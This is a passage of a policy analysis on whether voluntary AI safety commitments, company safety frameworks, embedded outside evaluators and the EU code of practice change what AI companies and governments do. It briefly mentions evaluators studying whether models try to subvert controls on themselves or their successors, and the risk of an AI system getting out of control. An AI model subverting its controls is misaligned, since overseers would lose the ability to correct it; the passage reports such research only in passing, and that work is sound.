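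Even whole states aren't isolated from each other, because Democratic legislators across the country share and adapt the wording of AI bills in a private group chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). If a treated legislator posts a well-drafted clause, control offices in other states may copy it, and the trial will underestimate the effect. The researchers could partly correct for this by searching bills for shared text. The copying would be worth studying anyway, because it could make a single good briefing far more valuable than its effect in one state suggests.

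The simplest way to test the effect of fellowships is a lottery. When more suitable offices want a fellow than a programme can supply, the programme could choose hosts at random and compare them with the equally keen offices that missed out. Programmes may dislike this because a fellow and an office need to get on, but they could limit the lottery to offices that the fellow has already agreed to join.

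With 20 hosts and 20 unsuccessful applicants, the trial would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to 60%. Five yearly rounds of the same size together could detect a rise from 20% to about 38%. Several programmes could reach that sample size sooner by pooling their results. If they had different funders and politics, the trial might also show whether the choice of programme affects which bills an office writes.

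## Do joint commitments change what companies and governments do?

A joint commitment puts more pressure on people to act than a briefing to a legislator does, because several companies or governments make the same promise in public and can complain when one of them breaks it. But after signing, a signatory still has to keep the promise, act differently from how it would have acted anyway, and reduce harm by doing so.

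The table applies this to a promise that AI companies made at the White House in 2023, to let outsiders test their models.

| Outcome | What would show it | Evidence on outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes the promise | A signed text | Seven companies signed in July 2023 and nine more by July 2024 |
| It keeps the promise | Records of the tests | Half of the 16 had published such evidence by the end of 2024 |
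| It acts differently as a result | A comparison with what it would have done anyway | OpenAI already used outside testers |
| Harm falls | Fewer or milder incidents than otherwise | Nobody appears to have measured this |

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations since it launched GPT-4, four months before the White House ceremony. It could therefore keep the promise in the third row without changing what it was already doing.

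### The White House commitments of 2023

The count in the second row comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments. One question was whether a company limits access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) to staff who need it. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by documents it had published by 31 December 2024.

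OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find flaws | 35% |
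| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues report both. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which scores 0% in one part of the paper and 100% in another. The top score is inflated because companies that made no sound or images got full credit for marking them. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

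These scores measure disclosure, not compliance. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero if it didn't say how. It would have a good reason not to, because describing the defences might help a thief.

Scoring can also give companies too much credit. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also did things that worked against the same goal. Self-reporting to international bodies has the same weakness. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, but that answer doesn't show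 how often it does so or what it does next.

The scores also involve a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. If they had assigned points at random, at the average rate, they would still have agreed on about half. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording, such as "protecting children".

The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments, so companies have mostly assessed themselves. Before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its own progress, describing a scorecard that rates each risk before and after safety measures. OpenAI filled in the scorecard and decided which level of risk was acceptable. The company had earlier pledged to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, who had led safety research there, said in 2024 that OpenAI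 hadn't kept this pledge, and The Decoder reported that Sam Altman then reaffirmed it. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the pledge because they had no figures for how it used its computers.

### Does joining an industry body make companies behave better?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored highest. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, which may have helped its members score higher.

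The comparison can't show that the forum caused its members' higher scores, however. The six members are the largest frontier developers and their backers, which have big safety teams and regularly publish long reports on their models. They were also six of the first seven companies to sign, so any effect of the forum is hard to separate from an effect of signing early. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, but this is weak evidence for the forum's effect because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Amazon and Meta earned some of their points for things they did before joining the forum in May 2024.

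Part of the gap comes from the scoring. One of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information on risks, and companies mostly earned that point by being in the forum. That question accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

The study includes no company that refused to sign, so it can't estimate the effect of the commitments. A better design would compare signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed, before and after July 2023, but there were few such companies.

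### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework explaining which dangers would lead it to hold back a model. The signatories included Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu, none of which had signed the White House commitments.

| Company | First framework |
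|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |

The promise can't have caused the first two frameworks, which were already public, or the third, which was ready when the summit opened. But three large companies published theirs in the month of the deadline, and xAI published a draft. This is fairly good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published, and perhaps whether they did. The EU was also drafting its own rules at the time, which gave them another reason to publish.

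When a company publishes a framework, it fulfils one promise and makes several more. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to measure dangerous capabilities before it deploys a model and to use safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and it can rewrite the framework. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

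The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the pledge in its original policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a case for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may leave a less careful one in front. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would pause when the leaders were close together, because none would have a significant lead. In the version of the race model where the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

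The frameworks changed what companies published and gave outsiders written commitments to hold companies to. They have been less reliable at limiting what companies do when compliance would hurt their business.

### Do separate frameworks leave a gap?

Mengesha describes the lack of a plan for responding together when prevention fails. That gap would remain even if every company kept its word. The attack on Hugging Face exposed it, and Wang and colleagues' scores offer a rough check on whether it is more general. By the end of 2024, nine of the 16 companies had shown that they shared information on risks with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared it with the government. Seven belonged to a body through which companies exchange such information, but having a place to talk is much less than knowing who would do what in an emergency.

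Mengesha's argument is conceptual, and he offers no data on what companies have arranged in private. Some may have emergency plans that they don't publish. He also credits company policies with "firm pre-commitments" to halt or withhold deployment when safeguards are missing, which looks too generous after Anthropic's change.

He suggests that transparency might improve coordination substantially even without a legal duty. Whether it would depends on what the companies stand to gain. Suppose two companies can stop an attack only if both shut down a service. Shutting down costs each company 10, and each loses 50 if the attack continues. If company A thinks that B will shut down with probability $q$, shutting down is worthwhile for A when

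$$50q > 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.2$$

A published plan could be enough here, because once A believes B will probably act, A has a reason to act too. Nobody needs to threaten either of them.

Suppose instead that A could stop the attack alone at a cost of 10, but this would save A only 5 and everyone else 45. A has no financial reason to act, whatever the others have written in their plans. Mengesha thinks AI preparedness is mostly like this second case, with costs falling on a few companies and benefits spread widely. The forfeitable bonds he proposes suit such a case better than transparency alone.

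Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much investment would be enough. AI companies don't know where the dangerous thresholds are either, and they can't find out by reading one another's plans.

Other fields have working arrangements. Nuclear regulators, for example, share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI companies could adopt something similar without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. But Mengesha warns that a company may still file a detailed plan that it has no ability or intention to carry out.

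### Cooperation between governments

Governments have also made joint promises. Twenty-nine of them signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, pledging to work together to identify AI risks and develop ways of testing for them. In November 2024, a network of government AI institutes met in San Francisco and agreed on six principles for assessing risk.

Some of the promised cooperation happened. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. The network's first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, showed that small differences in method could change the results. This finding is useful if countries want to rely on one another's tests, but it doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The institutes had no power to stop a release, and they depended on companies for access.

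It is harder to say what the governments would have done without the summit. Britain had set up a taskforce on frontier AI earlier in 2023, and its institute grew out of that taskforce. The summit probably helped spread the idea abroad, since several other countries set up institutes within about a year. Political support has been less steady. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025.

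Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The events of 2026 are a modest test of this idea. According to Axios, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the two sides were due to talk again by November.

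An agreement to talk is only the first of the four outcomes. The incident channel would matter if one government used it to warn the other about an AI system that was out of control. The two governments might well keep such a warning secret, so they could keep this promise without the public knowing. The timing is weak evidence that the attack brought the two countries together, because they had trade and military matters to discuss anyway.

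### The pledges of September 2026

The attack was more clearly connected to what companies promised next. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord has four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls on models, a team to check that those controls work, and outside evaluation.

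#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

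Anthropic had therefore largely kept its promise to one evaluator within five weeks. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons section of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

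#### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. OpenAI's arrangement with one of them, Apollo Research, can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records |
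| Company's power over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's reply to redactions | Can challenge them publicly | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

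This is serious work, but employees don't usually have to stay within an agreed scope for six weeks. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired him, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the published terms support his main point. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak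 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of the pledge. A company that has made both a strong promise and a weak one can choose which to be judged by.

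#### Did the pledges change anything?

Both companies had used outside evaluators before, and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the previous year. Giving evaluators desks inside the company and the right to publish without its approval goes further. Reuters reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. A public pledge may have strengthened METR's position, because failed talks would have embarrassed Anthropic. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed a company's conduct, but it is only suggestive, because the companies also faced investigations and public anger. California sued OpenAI on the day OpenAI announced its pilots.

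Whether the evaluators will reduce harm depends on what happens to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Reports will eventually reveal a good deal about access, but outsiders will find it harder to learn whether a finding delayed a release.

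Progress on the accord itself has been slower. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the administration met the signatories on 3 December and set dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
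| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

More than two months after the ceremony, the accord had produced a timetable. It improves on the 2023 commitments because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But none of the timetable's milestones requires a company to publish what the auditor finds, the same weakness Wang and colleagues identified in the earlier promises. The milestones also deal with each company's own controls, so they don't address the gap Mengesha identified.

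### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary only in the sense that a company can refuse to sign it. A company that refuses must still follow the AI Act's rules and show in another way that it complies, as with the code on marking AI content. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

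OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which may be true. But Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which carried no penalties, and a company also has more reason to worry about the wording of a promise when a regulator might use it.

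OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests that legal backing may change which risks a company covers. OpenAI wrote it to meet several laws, including California's, and to explain its compliance with the European code. It covers cybersecurity, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". OpenAI had removed the closely related risk of persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025. The European code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so a code tied to law seems to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had dropped when it was free to choose.

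That is evidence only about a document, and OpenAI may have kept studying persuasion elsewhere in the meantime. Still, it is a clearer difference from what would have happened without the commitments than anything in the White House scores.

### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters say voluntary commitments prepare the way for law. The companies that signed at the White House said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Voluntary frameworks then gave California a model for SB 53, and developers that already had one could hardly argue that producing one was impossible. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was also considering giving the White House accord legal force.

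The opposing view is that a promise lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Crowell & Moring note that the accord came amid mounting calls for regulation, and that Trump described it as "self-policing". In June he had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the scheme. They may have done so because they hoped to avoid a binding law, or because they thought it sensible.

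The bill by Trahan and Obernolte to require safety tests already had no vote in sight in late September, before the companies signed the accord. The accord can't have caused that delay, though it might prolong it. Voluntary promises also didn't stop California from passing SB 53 or suing OpenAI.

The evidence that promises lead to laws is stronger than the evidence that they replace laws, because researchers can trace a requirement from a company's policy into a statute. But this comparison is biased, since there is no text to find when nobody introduces a bill because a promise seemed sufficient.

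Both effects may occur, but in different places. In California, legislators wanted a law and could use the companies' documents to write one. In Washington, the president preferred to avoid regulation, and the accord gave him an alternative to offer. His Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.
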